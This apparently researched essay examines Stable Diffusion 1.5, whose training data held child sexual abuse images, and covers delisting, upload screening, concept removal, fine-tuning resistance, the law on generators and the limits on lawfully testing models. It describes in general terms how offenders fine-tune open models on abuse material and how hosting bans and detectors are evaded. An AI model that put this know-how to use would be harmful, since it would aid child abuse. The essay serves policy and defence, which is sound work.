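It was unclear who should withdraw Stable Diffusion 1.5 because so many organisations were involved in it. According to Thorn, the company Runway released the model in October 2022, building on earlier work with a research group at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Stability AI supplied the computing power. The training images came from LAION-5B, a dataset that Stability AI and Hugging Face had helped to fund. Hugging Face hosted both the dataset and the model.

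Stability AI had released version 1.0 two months earlier, also with open weights. It came with a licence and a filter that blocked sexual images. *Video Deepfake Abuse* points out that a developer can't enforce a licence on copies it can't see, and that anyone who downloaded the model could switch the filter off. OpenAI's DALL-E 2, from the same year, stayed on OpenAI's servers. Researchers got some sexual images out of it, but the paper found no evidence that it had been used on a large scale to make sexual images of specific people. Keeping the weights closed probably explains much of the difference, though OpenAI had also filtered its training data.

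In June 2023, Stanford Internet Observatory and Thorn reported that people were using open models to make CSAM. Thiel's audit of LAION-5B followed in December. Fortune quotes him as saying that "legitimate platforms" could stop offering old versions of Stable Diffusion for download, particularly those that had no safeguards and that people often used to make abusive images. Thorn later asked hosting sites to remove every model trained on CSAM, including those derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5, and to restore them only after someone had rebuilt them without the abusive images.

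Version 1.5 stayed on Hugging Face for eight months after the audit. In the summer of 2024, David Evan Harris and David Willner asked the companies involved why it was still there, for an essay they were writing with advice from Thorn. The essay, IEEE Spectrum's *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), reports that the model was downloaded from Hugging Face more than six million times in the previous month, more than any other image generator on the site. The number of people who downloaded it was probably much smaller, since software often downloads the same model repeatedly. Hugging Face didn't directly answer Harris and Willner's question, but recommended a different version that suppresses inappropriate images.

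Shortly before the essay appeared, the model disappeared from Hugging Face. Harris and Willner thought their questions had prompted this. ABC News reported that Runway told the press it was retiring old research models. Hugging Face said only that it had not removed the model.

Civitai, a site where hobbyists share image models, kept version 1.5. It told Harris and Willner that it didn't know what the model had been trained on and would remove it only if there was evidence of misuse. This was a poor answer, because Thiel's audit and the earlier report on misuse were both public, and Civitai had signed the Safety by Design commitments four months before. The principles behind those commitments, as IEEE Spectrum summarises them, include removing models known to have been trained on CSAM.

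The model's descendants are still widely used. *Video Deepfake Abuse* counted 37,075 models on one large hosting site that were built on Stable Diffusion 1.x for sexual content. Its reported ratio of sexual to other models implies about 75,000 more for other purposes. *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), a study of fake nude images on an anonymous forum, attributes 42.4% of the images to the Stable Diffusion family. That figure includes a later model, SDXL, and isn't a count of CSAM, so it doesn't show how much abuse still involves version 1.5. Kale and colleagues state that most AI-generated abusive material now comes from open models.

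### Why nobody can recall the weights

A model's weights are an ordinary file. Anyone who has the file can run it offline, copy it or give it to a friend without involving the developer. The provider of a closed model can quickly replace it for every user, but when the developer of an open model publishes a safer version, people who prefer the old one will keep it.

Asking people to delete their copies of a model would achieve very little. If 100,000 people have the file and 99.9% of them delete it, 100 people still have it, and any of them could upload it again the next day.

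Some developers ask people for contact details and agreement to a set of rules before they download a model. Mai and colleagues note that this can record who obtained the model but can't control what they do with it. Developers can also build an invisible watermark into a model's pictures, which might help the police link an image on a seized computer to the model that made it. Researchers disagree on whether such marks survive fine-tuning, and the marks help only after someone has made an image.

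### What delisting achieves

When a hosting site delists a model, it stops offering the file to the public. Committed offenders, whom Thorn describes as highly driven and often technically skilled, will mostly have a copy already or know someone who does. Delisting has more effect on people who would try the model only if it were easy to download, and on hobbyists who would otherwise build new models on it without knowing it was contaminated.

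*Video Deepfake Abuse* argues that obstacles reduce harm even when they don't stop everybody. It is responding to the common objection that one site's decision makes no difference if another site still has the file, which it calls the "cat-out-of-the-bag" argument. Mai and colleagues cite crime prevention research that offers some support for obstacles, suggesting that crimes become less common when they take more effort. But nobody appears to have measured whether fewer people made abusive images after version 1.5 left Hugging Face.

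The nearest thing to a test of a hosting ban came in May 2025, when Civitai, under pressure from new regulations and payment companies, banned models designed to reproduce the likeness of real people. 404 Media called the ban a major blow to people making sexual deepfakes. Those people then saved more than 5,000 of the banned models and uploaded them to Hugging Face. Hugging Face's rules prohibited such models, but it left some up for nearly five months despite repeated removal requests. A ban by a single site evidently moves much of the problem elsewhere. Kale and colleagues recommend that hosting sites agree on shared rules and enforce them consistently, which would leave fewer places to upload banned models.

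### The case for open weights

Delisting also makes things harder for people who have done nothing wrong. If hosting sites fully followed Thorn's advice, they would remove tens of thousands of models that people use for landscapes, cartoons or product pictures. Someone running a model at home pays no subscription, can keep private pictures off a company's servers, and doesn't have to worry that a provider will change the model or close the service.

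Researchers also need open models. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* how rarely Stable Diffusion reproduces its training images, and Verma and colleagues estimated how many pictures it needs to imitate a face. Outsiders could do this work because they had the weights and a public list of the training images. For most closed models they have neither, and must accept the company's account of what it trained on and how well its safeguards work. It would be wrong to penalize only the developer that disclosed the most.

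These are good arguments for having open models, but weaker ones for keeping this particular model on public sites. Newer open models produce better pictures, so most hobbyists would lose little by switching. An archive could supply version 1.5 to researchers who need to repeat old experiments. Derived models are a harder case. Each one still carries whatever the base model learned from the abusive images, but removing them all would destroy a great deal of harmless work and probably only slightly reduce what anyone can generate. A reasonable compromise would be to delist the base model, remove derived models made for sexual content, and stop accepting new models built on version 1.5. Survivors may think this too lenient, and hosting sites should ask them before settling on it.

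### Contamination after release

LAION-5B was contaminated by accident, but some offenders now deliberately train models on abusive images. Thorn reports that they have fine-tuned models derived from Stable Diffusion 1.5 on real CSAM, including images of known victims, to produce new images of the same children.

People also fine-tune models that others have already fine-tuned, and upload the results again. If C₀ is the set of abusive images in the original training data, and C₁ to Cₖ are those that later users added in k rounds of fine-tuning, the contamination of the final model is

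$$C = C_0 \cup C_1 \cup \dots \cup C_k$$

The original developer controls only the data used in the first round of training. Even if that data contained no abusive images, the version in circulation may have been trained on some in later rounds, and usually nobody has published a record of the data used in those rounds.

The same number of abusive images probably also does more damage in fine-tuning than in base training. Known abusive images were a tiny fraction of Stable Diffusion's base training data, but an offender's collection may contain nothing else. The model can then learn a victim's likeness far more thoroughly, and is more likely to memorise particular images.

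Ó Ciardha and colleagues write that a mainstream model whose developer follows best practice in curating its data should not, in principle, produce CSAM on request. Even if that is true at release, it stops being true of any copy that an offender has altered. Many alterations don't involve illegal images. According to Thorn, the models most popular with offenders are versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 further trained on adult sexual content, generally by hobbyists. Such training can be lawful, and it strengthens one of the two concepts that a model needs to combine to produce CSAM.

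Training a base model on clean data keeps known victims' images out of the model that everyone starts from and can force an offender to do more work, but it can't keep an open model safe by itself.

### Screening uploaded models

Hosting sites can check models when somebody uploads them. This matters most for add-on files, which contain only the changes that fine-tuning makes to a model's weights. They are small, easy to share, and work only with a base model. Mai and colleagues cite a study that found that about 35,000 of these files on public sites could generate non-consensual images of particular people.

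Some sites compare uploads with a list of hashes of models known to be optimised for CSAM. Kale and colleagues explain that these cryptographic hashes miss a model that somebody has changed even slightly. Compiling the list is also difficult, because it can mean visiting forums dedicated to child abuse, which is legally risky and distressing. Otherwise, sites mostly remove models only after people flag them.

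Sites can also check a model's name, description and sample pictures. This catches uploaders who openly say what their model is for, but others can describe theirs as something else. Researchers are developing ways to inspect a model's weights without generating any images, which would make screening much harder to evade.

A person who finds a model made to imitate her has few good options. A site can hash an intimate image of her that someone posts and block further copies, but no equivalent exists for a model. The site could check her complaint by generating pictures and comparing them with her, but that would create more of the images she wants gone.

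Even very good screening for models specialised for abuse would miss Stable Diffusion 1.5, because it is a general-purpose model. Removing it requires a separate decision based on what is known about its training data. Screening also does nothing about files that people exchange privately.

### Removing a concept from the weights

A developer can try to suppress an unwanted concept in a finished model instead of training a new one. Many methods retrain the image network a little so that it responds to the unwanted concept as though the user had asked for something harmless. In the notation used earlier for the network's noise estimates, the aim is

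$$\epsilon_{\text{new}}(z_t, t, c_{\text{unwanted}}) \approx \epsilon_{\text{old}}(z_t, t, c_{\text{neutral}})$$

For example, a developer who wanted to remove dragons could train the model to respond to "dragon" as it would to "animal". Requests for dragons would then produce animals such as cats and horses, and other requests should produce much the same images as before.

Developers can use concept removal to reduce a trained model's ability to generate CSAM. Some methods need only a written description of the concept, so the developer doesn't have to possess illegal images. Concept removal also costs far less than training a model from scratch, but users can often reverse it.

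Training a model not to respond to certain words also doesn't remove the influence of the abusive images on the rest of the model. Kale and colleagues argue that CSAM calls for exact unlearning, which guarantees that the images have no effect on anything the model produces. The standard method is to retrain the model without them. A survivor who objects to companies using a model trained on images of her abuse would still have good reason to object if the model had only stopped responding to certain words.

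The more basic difficulty with Stable Diffusion 1.5 is that the cleaned model would be a new file, and offenders would keep the original. Hosting sites could replace the original with the cleaned version, which would help ordinary users avoid producing abusive images by accident.

### Training a model to resist fine-tuning

Some researchers are trying to build open models that are hard to adapt for harmful purposes. Kale and colleagues describe work on "self-destructing" models, which get worse when somebody fine-tunes them for a forbidden task. One way to train such a model is to rehearse the attack. The developer repeatedly simulates harmful fine-tuning, sees how well it worked, and adjusts the original weights so that it works less well next time. In symbols, the developer looks for weights θ that minimise

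$$L_{\text{useful}}(\theta) - \lambda\, L_{\text{forbidden}}(\theta')$$

where L_useful is the model's error on legitimate tasks, θ′ is the set of weights after the simulated attack, L_forbidden is the error on the forbidden task at that point, and λ sets how much performance the developer will sacrifice for protection. The minus sign means that the developer wants the attacker's error to stay high.

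Early results are promising. *Video Deepfake Abuse* describes a 2025 method by Abdalla and colleagues that combines concept removal with resistance to fine-tuning. Their image models withstood a limited amount of fine-tuning on sexual content and could still learn from harmless images. A more patient attacker might well succeed, but imperfect protection could still deter some people.

Rehearsing a fine-tuning attack normally requires examples of the forbidden task, which developers can't lawfully use for CSAM. Blocking fine-tuning on all sexual content, or on all pictures of children, would also stop people from adapting the model for lawful purposes. Ideally, a model could be fine-tuned on either kind of image alone but would resist fine-tuning on the two together. Kale and colleagues say this is largely unexplored, and that strategies against fine-tuning through add-on files, which offenders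 often use, are lacking.

Commercial developers have shown little sign of adopting any of these measures. *Video Deepfake Abuse* examined ten popular open video models and found that none of their developers reported testing what the model could do after harmful fine-tuning. A developer who tests only the released version learns little about the fine-tuned versions people will use for abuse.

### Replacing the model

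Rebuilding Stable Diffusion 1.5 on clean data would require training it again from scratch, and Runway and Stability AI have little commercial reason to do that for a model from 2022. It makes more sense to train a new and better model on screened data and encourage people to switch. Datasets for this already exist, such as MONET, whose builders used LAION's clean-up. Thorn suggests that large institutions publish more such datasets after an independent audit, because hobbyists may not have access to the tools for finding CSAM.

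Licensed images are another possible source of training data. A photo agency usually knows who supplied a picture, so its collection is less likely to include abusive images than one gathered by a web crawler. But a licence to use a picture doesn't establish the ages of the people in it. A model trained on a licensed collection could also learn to combine children with sexual content if the collection had plenty of both.

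People also have to want to use the replacement model. Stability AI removed adult content from the training data of Stable Diffusion 2, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* gives counts that suggest how users responded. The figures for other models are calculated from ratios the paper reports.

| Base model | Derived models for sexual content | Other derived models | Sexual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | About 75,700 | 33% |
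| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | About 930 | 17% |

The paper presents the fall from 37,075 to 186 as a success for filtering, though it acknowledges that other factors may have contributed. But the number of other models also fell, by a factor of about eighty. Sexual content's share of what people built was half as large on version 2, which is an improvement, but most of the drop came because people built so little on version 2. Some avoided it because of the filtering and others because of unrelated changes. Those who stayed with version 1.5 kept using a contaminated model.

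A replacement model trained on clean data will do the most good if it is clearly better than the old model at ordinary tasks. Many users will ignore it if the main difference is the images it won't generate.

### What the law says about weights

Lawmakers have begun to ban tools for making abusive images as well as the images themselves. Mai and colleagues compare the law in England and Wales with that in the United States. US federal law covers abuse images but not the tools, though some states have gone further.

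| Law | What it prohibits | What matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Crime and Policing Act 2026 (England and Wales) | Creating, possessing or distributing an image generator made to produce CSAM | Intent |
| Responsible AI Governance Act 2025 (Texas) | Developing or distributing an AI system with the sole intent of producing CSAM | Intent |
| HB 0769 (Tennessee) | Knowingly producing, possessing or distributing tools designed to create CSAM | Design |
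| HF 1606 (Minnesota) | Letting users of a website, software or other service "nudify" a picture of an identifiable person | Function |

An unmodified copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 would probably be legal under the first three laws, because its makers built it for general use. A version fine-tuned on CSAM to produce more of it should fall under the British offence and probably Tennessee's. The Texas wording is narrower, since a defendant could argue that the model also had some other purpose. Minnesota's law applies to services whatever their makers intended, but exempts those that require real technical or artistic skill from the user, so it seems aimed at one-click apps rather than downloadable weights.

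Proving intent may be difficult. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions in either country to serve as a guide. If the police seize a computer with a model on it but no prompts or pictures, they may have to rely on evidence of how the owner obtained the model or how somebody advertised it. An offender might also use several components that are each harmless alone, so no single file is clearly an illegal generator.

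Harris and Willner suggested a simpler rule that would ban providing any AI system that can produce CSAM. This would avoid arguments about intent, but it would cover many general-purpose models, possibly including some that were never trained on abusive images. Developers also can't lawfully test whether their own models would break such a rule. A better approach would be to keep intent as the test for criminal offences and separately require developers and hosting sites to take reasonable precautions, such as screening training data and delisting models known to be contaminated.

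The law has not settled whether weights trained on illegal images are themselves illegal images. A Forbes article reproduced in the AI Incident Database raised the question in December 2023, just after Thiel's audit. Official guidance covers data that someone can convert into an abuse image, so Mai and colleagues see the technical issue as whether anyone can recover a specific image from the weights. Nearly all the abusive images used to train the base version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 are probably unrecoverable, because the model memorised so few images of any kind. Models that offenders fine-tuned on a small collection are much more likely to have memorised some of it, but researchers have tested this less.

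If a court decided that training on CSAM was enough by itself to make a model illegal, everyone with a copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5 could be in possession of illegal material, including researchers and people who had used it only to make harmless images. Hosting sites would have to remove the model at once, which is what Thorn wants, but delisting it can achieve the same result without making its users criminals.

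### The claims against Stability AI

In July 2026, three Tennessee teenagers who had already sued xAI added Stability AI as a defendant. Michigan Public's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material* (2026) quotes their new allegation that the app used to turn their photographs into CSAM "relied on Stability AI's image-producing tools". The complaint includes claims of negligence, defective design and public nuisance. According to Lieff Cabraser, one of the plaintiffs' law firms, the teenagers want to represent everyone in the United States whose childhood photographs were turned into sexual images with an app built on Stability AI's models.

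They accuse the company of training early models on CSAM. They also say it adopted stronger restrictions in a later version, found that users didn't like them, and dropped them from the next release to win users back.

In 2024, Stability AI told IEEE Spectrum that it neither released nor maintained version 1.5, and that it used filtered datasets for later models. Its denial that it released version 1.5 is consistent with Thorn's account, in which Runway released it, but Stability AI paid for the computing and had released version 1.0 itself. Stability AI later told NPR that any suggestion that safety is not a top priority "is categorically wrong", and that it has put robust safeguards in place.

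Thiel's audit supports the claim about the training data, but the plaintiffs will find it harder to connect the contamination to what happened to them. They would have to show that the app used a model trained on the abusive images and that those images affected what the model could do. The images probably contributed little to Stable Diffusion's general ability, and the likenesses came from the plaintiffs' own photographs.

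The allegation about dropped restrictions is more directly connected to the injury, because an app that undresses people in photographs depends on a model that can draw naked bodies. *Video Deepfake Abuse* gives the allegation some support. The paper found that sexual use rose sharply with SDXL, the version after Stable Diffusion 2, and infers that Stability AI had gone back to training on sexual images. But the company's technical report on SDXL doesn't say whether the training data included any, and users could have added the ability to generate them through fine-tuning. Stability AI's internal records could show what it removed and why. The plaintiffs also need to establish which of its models the app used and whether the app's makers had altered it.

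## How can a model be tested when generating the images is a crime?

For now, almost everyone has to test indirectly. In the United States, only the police may generate CSAM to test whether a model can produce it. Britain has passed a law that will let approved organisations run such tests, but the scheme was not yet operating in November 2026. Researchers have learned to recognise, without generating images, some of the add-on files that adapt a model for abuse. In one study, their method caught all 126 such files in the sample.

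None of these indirect tests can measure how much of a base model's ability comes from abusive images in its training data. The British law may eventually allow a comparison that could measure this, but the testers would probably have to create thousands of new abuse images.

### Who may do what in the United States

Kale and colleagues summarise what American law allows each group to do.

| | General public | AI developers | Hotlines | Police |
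|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold CSAM | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Get hashes of it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train on it | No | No, with narrow exceptions | Yes | Yes |
| Generate it | No | No | No | Yes |

A company that detects CSAM on its own platform may sometimes convert it into numerical embeddings and train a detector on those. To work with the images themselves, it must partner with a hotline or the police. Hotlines can give outside developers of detection tools limited, secure access to the images, but can't test an image generator by trying to make it produce CSAM.

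The law on wholly synthetic images is less clear than it appears in the last row. Mai and colleagues explain that the Supreme Court ruled in 2002 that such images are protected speech unless they are obscene or show an identifiable child. Whether an image is obscene depends partly on community standards and artistic value. Testers can't know in advance what a model will generate, so the ruling offers them little protection.

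Developers normally look for weaknesses by red teaming, or deliberately trying to make a model misbehave. Testers write prompts meant to produce forbidden images, see which ones work, and use the results to improve the safeguards. But *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026) points out that trying to generate CSAM is illegal in the United States, whatever the tester's purpose and even if the attempt fails.

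Kale and colleagues found that developers report either testing harmless stand-ins or not testing for CSAM at all. They also checked the public documentation of 14 widely used image and video generators. Five had none, and only two, both versions of OpenAI's Sora, had documentation that described an evaluation concerning CSAM. Companies may test more than they disclose, but outsiders can't compare their results, because nobody could lawfully publish a standard set of test images.

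### The British testing defence

British developers faced the same obstacle. IWF (2025) noted that testers risked committing an offence even if they created an illegal image by accident. Hanson (2025), the Home Office minister responsible, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that developers therefore couldn't tell when their safeguards failed or check whether a fix had worked.

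Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 allows the government to create a defence for testers it has authorised. Generating CSAM would remain a crime for everyone else. The defence would cover testing whether a technology can create illegal material, and investigating whether somebody made or adapted it for that purpose. According to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*, the government could also let organisations possess the specialised image generators that the Act bans. The original proposal covered only CSAM, and Hanson's amendments added non-consensual intimate imagery, extreme pornography and advice on grooming children.

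The Act doesn't specify what kinds of organisation can qualify. In *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, says it expects a small number to qualify, such as AI developers and charities. The IWF expects to be among them. The government can attach conditions to an authorisation, make it a criminal offence to break them, charge fees, and withdraw the authorisation. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reports that the government also plans a group of experts to oversee data security and the researchers' wellbeing.

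Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to make regulations. In November, Mai and colleagues said the defence was not yet operational. They found no comparable exemption in the United States. Tech Policy Press' *How Congress Could Stifle the Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* also reports that federal law doesn't protect companies or researchers who want to run such tests.

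The British scheme permits testing but doesn't require it, so a careless company can choose not to apply. BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reports that some campaigners said more needed to be done when the government announced the plan. AISI warns that testing a base model before release can't fully prevent misuse, since offenders can alter an open model afterwards.

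### Testing the two concepts separately

Tech Policy Press describes a lawful shortcut that Thorn suggests. If a model can generate images of both children and nude adults, the developer should assume that it can also produce sexual images of children.

This is a sensible rule for deciding when a model needs more safeguards. A model that can't draw one of the two, such as the early OpenAI model trained without pictures of people, is probably much safer. But the rule is a poor measure of ability, because a model that can draw both can still be bad at combining them. It also can't show which of two failing models is worse, or whether a developer's changes have made a model less likely to combine the two.

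Researchers can test a model's ability to combine concepts with a harmless pair, such as the child wearing glasses that Creţu and colleagues used, but nobody knows how well the results carry over to abusive images. Mai and colleagues suggest that organisations authorised under section 111 could repeat such experiments on the real material. This may be one of the best uses of the British defence, because if a few authorised tests showed which proxies predict the results for abusive images, everyone else could use those proxies lawfully.

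### Inspecting an add-on without making pictures

Hosting sites need to know whether an add-on file, called a LoRA, adapts a model to produce CSAM. The file's description may not show this. *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (Africa, Heine and colleagues, 2026) examined 63,288 add-ons from a large hosting site and found detailed training records for only about a fifth of them.

Suriyakumar and colleagues, a team from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, developed a method called Gaussian probing. They load the add-on into its base model, feed in random noise without any prompt, and let the network remove the noise as usual. Instead of turning the result into a picture, they record the activity inside the network. In its simplest form, the record is the average

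$$\Phi = \frac{1}{mT} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t(\nu_j)$$

where ν_j is one of m samples of noise and H_t is the network's internal activity at step t of T. A simple classifier then learns to tell the averages of harmless, adult and CSAM add-ons apart.

The researchers never held the CSAM add-ons, which stayed with organisations authorised to have them. They tested add-ons for three base models, and the classifier missed none. But the samples were small. If the true miss rate is q, the chance of catching all n add-ons is (1 − q)ⁿ, so a perfect score does not show that the true miss rate is zero.

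| CSAM add-ons in the sample | Missed | Highest miss rate compatible with this result (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 0 | 15% |
| 34 | 0 | 8% |
| 74 | 0 | 4% |

The classifier also raised false alarms, labelling under 1% of harmless add-ons as CSAM for two of the base models and 4.21% for the third. Because of computing and security limits, the researchers used only four samples of noise for the third model instead of 512, which may have made the results worse. They also suspect that some of the adult add-ons the classifier flagged had been trained on CSAM.

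Electronics For You's *Researchers develop safer method for detecting harmful AI adaptations* reported that the method, presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning, achieved "100% accuracy". That figure matches only the share of CSAM add-ons the method caught and doesn't count false alarms. Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against treating their results as a claim of near-perfect detection in practice.

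If a site screened 200,000 harmless add-ons a month, a false-alarm rate of 1% would produce 2,000 wrong flags. The site's staff couldn't lawfully check a flag by generating pictures, so they would have to rely on the uploader's description and history, or ask the police. A flag therefore justifies holding a file back for review, but it is weak evidence for accusing the file's maker of a crime.

Africa and colleagues, who work at AISI, developed a method that doesn't run the model at all. It reads the add-on's changes to the weights directly. In a simplified form, the change to one layer of the network is

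$$\Delta W = \gamma\, w\, a^{\top}$$

where a is the cue that triggers the change, w is what the add-on then contributes to the picture, and γ is how strongly it does so. The method extracts w from each layer and gives the results to a classifier. This takes little computing power. It also avoids a legal question about Gaussian probing, which may briefly leave a compressed picture in the computer's memory even though nobody expands it.

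They trained add-ons on synthetic faces of children, youths and adults, and tested whether the classifier could identify which age group each add-on was trained on. It scored 0.993 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing, compared with 0.967 for Gaussian probing. It made no confident mistakes on 627 add-ons for unrelated subjects, such as birds and landscapes. On a broader test with seven kinds of subject, Gaussian probing did slightly better, and combining the two methods worked better than using either alone.

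Africa and colleagues did not test any CSAM add-ons. Their detector recognises add-ons trained on children's faces, which would include one a parent made for a storybook about their daughter. A hosting site would need a second detector for sexual content, and nobody has published a test of whether the two together would reliably identify CSAM add-ons. The researchers also found two moderately effective ways to evade their detector and withheld the details.

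Both methods look for add-ons that somebody has specialised, so they can miss a harmful ability that comes from combining several harmless files. Suriyakumar and colleagues leave open whether a similar method would work on a base model, so neither method can yet help test Stable Diffusion 1.5.

### Checking whether an image was in the training data

The simplest form of membership inference adds noise to a known image and measures how well the model estimates that noise. Models usually do this slightly better for images they were trained on, so an unusually small error suggests that the image was in the training data. The test doesn't generate an image, but the tester has to possess the original, so in the United States testing for CSAM is mostly limited to hotlines and the police.

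A model can also make a small error on an image it was never trained on, because some images are easy to estimate. When a tester checks many images, false alarms can far outnumber the real matches, as they did in Amazon's scans. Suppose a hotline tested 16 million known images, roughly the number of hashes on the lists that LAION used, and 2,236 of them had been in the training data. If the method found all of those but wrongly flagged 1% of the others, it would raise about 160,000 false alarms, and only 1.4% of the flagged images would have been in the training data.

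Add-ons are easier to test than base models, because an add-on trained repeatedly on a few images fits them much more closely than a base model fits any one of its billions. *Detecting inappropriate material used to train AI image generation models* (2026) studies ways to tell, without generating any images, whether somebody fine-tuned a model on illegal images, even when the maker has disguised the prompts that work.

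Mai and colleagues suggest that investigators may learn more by testing whether a model was trained on images of a particular person than by testing for a particular photograph. If a victim's images have circulated for years, investigators would not have to guess which ones an offender used. But a model may have learned her face from ordinary photographs, so investigators would also need to show that it had learned her face together with sexual content. No existing method can show this yet.

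Another approach is extraction, which means trying to make a model reproduce images it has memorised. In principle, this could reveal abuse images that no hotline has catalogued. Kale and colleagues note that current techniques would involve prompting the model for CSAM, which is illegal in the United States.

### Which tests bear on contamination

Most of these tests show what a model can do, or what someone has adapted it to do, but reveal little about where the ability came from.

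| Test | What a positive result shows | What it says about contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to generate CSAM | The model can produce it | Nothing by itself |
| Testing the two concepts separately | The model has the parts to combine | Nothing |
| Inspecting an add-on | Somebody probably specialised it for CSAM | The add-on's maker may have used abusive images |
| Membership inference | A known image was probably in the training data | The data were contaminated, but not how much difference it made |

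Measuring that difference requires comparing a contaminated model with one trained on the same data without the abusive images. Contaminated models already exist, so nobody would need to train a new one on CSAM. A researcher could train a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 without the abusive images, and an authorised British tester could then try to generate CSAM with both versions. Section 111 seems broad enough to allow this, although the regulations may be narrower. The section probably wouldn't cover training a new model on abusive images, because that is making a technology rather than testing one.

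The twin would be imperfect. Many of the original links have died, so rebuilding the dataset exactly may be impossible, and unknown abuse images could remain in what survives. The difference might also be small. Take the invented success rates used earlier, 10% with the abusive images and 9% without. For an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level of significance, the number of pictures needed from each model is

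$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.10 \times 0.90 + 0.09 \times 0.91)}{(0.10 - 0.09)^2} \approx 13{,}500$$

The testers would generate 27,000 pictures, about 2,600 of them abusive. This would be very hard to justify, especially since developers should remove known abuse images whatever the result. Researchers should first run the experiment with harmless concepts.

### The harm that testing can do

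A picture made in an authorised test is still an image of child sexual abuse. Mai and colleagues describe generating a new image as revictimisation. This is clearest when a model has learned a real child's likeness, because the test may create a new image of that child being abused. Kale and colleagues warn that licensed testing also needs careful controls to prevent leaks and misuse.

The objection is strong, but it doesn't apply equally to every test. A developer who wants to know whether a new model can produce CSAM can stop at the first abusive picture. If 3,000 varied attempts produce none, the developer can be about 95% confident that the success rate for attempts of that kind is below 0.1%. If an attempt does produce one, discovering this before release could prevent far more abusive images than the test created. Repeating the test on an old open model that offenders already use would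 achieve much less, because nobody can withdraw the copies.

Testing can also harm the people who do it. Kale and colleagues cite evidence that viewing CSAM can cause trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder, mostly from studies of police officers and content moderators. It is unclear how viewing it affects red-teamers. Software can write prompts and blur pictures before anyone sees them, but people still have to do some of the work, because image models react unpredictably to unusual prompts and offenders keep finding new ones. Studying whether blurring and similar measures help red-teamers would require cooperation from their employers, who may have little reason to offer it.

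Investigators can avoid most of this by inspecting a model's weights. Nobody has to look at abusive images to build or use Africa and colleagues' detector, though the team still followed wellbeing rules because of the subject. Suriyakumar and colleagues needed adult pornography to train some of their add-ons. They removed anything that Thorn's software flagged as possible CSAM, but acknowledged that some of the remaining pictures might show adults who had never consented to their use. They said they would delete the pornography datasets, and the add-ons trained on them, when they published the paper.
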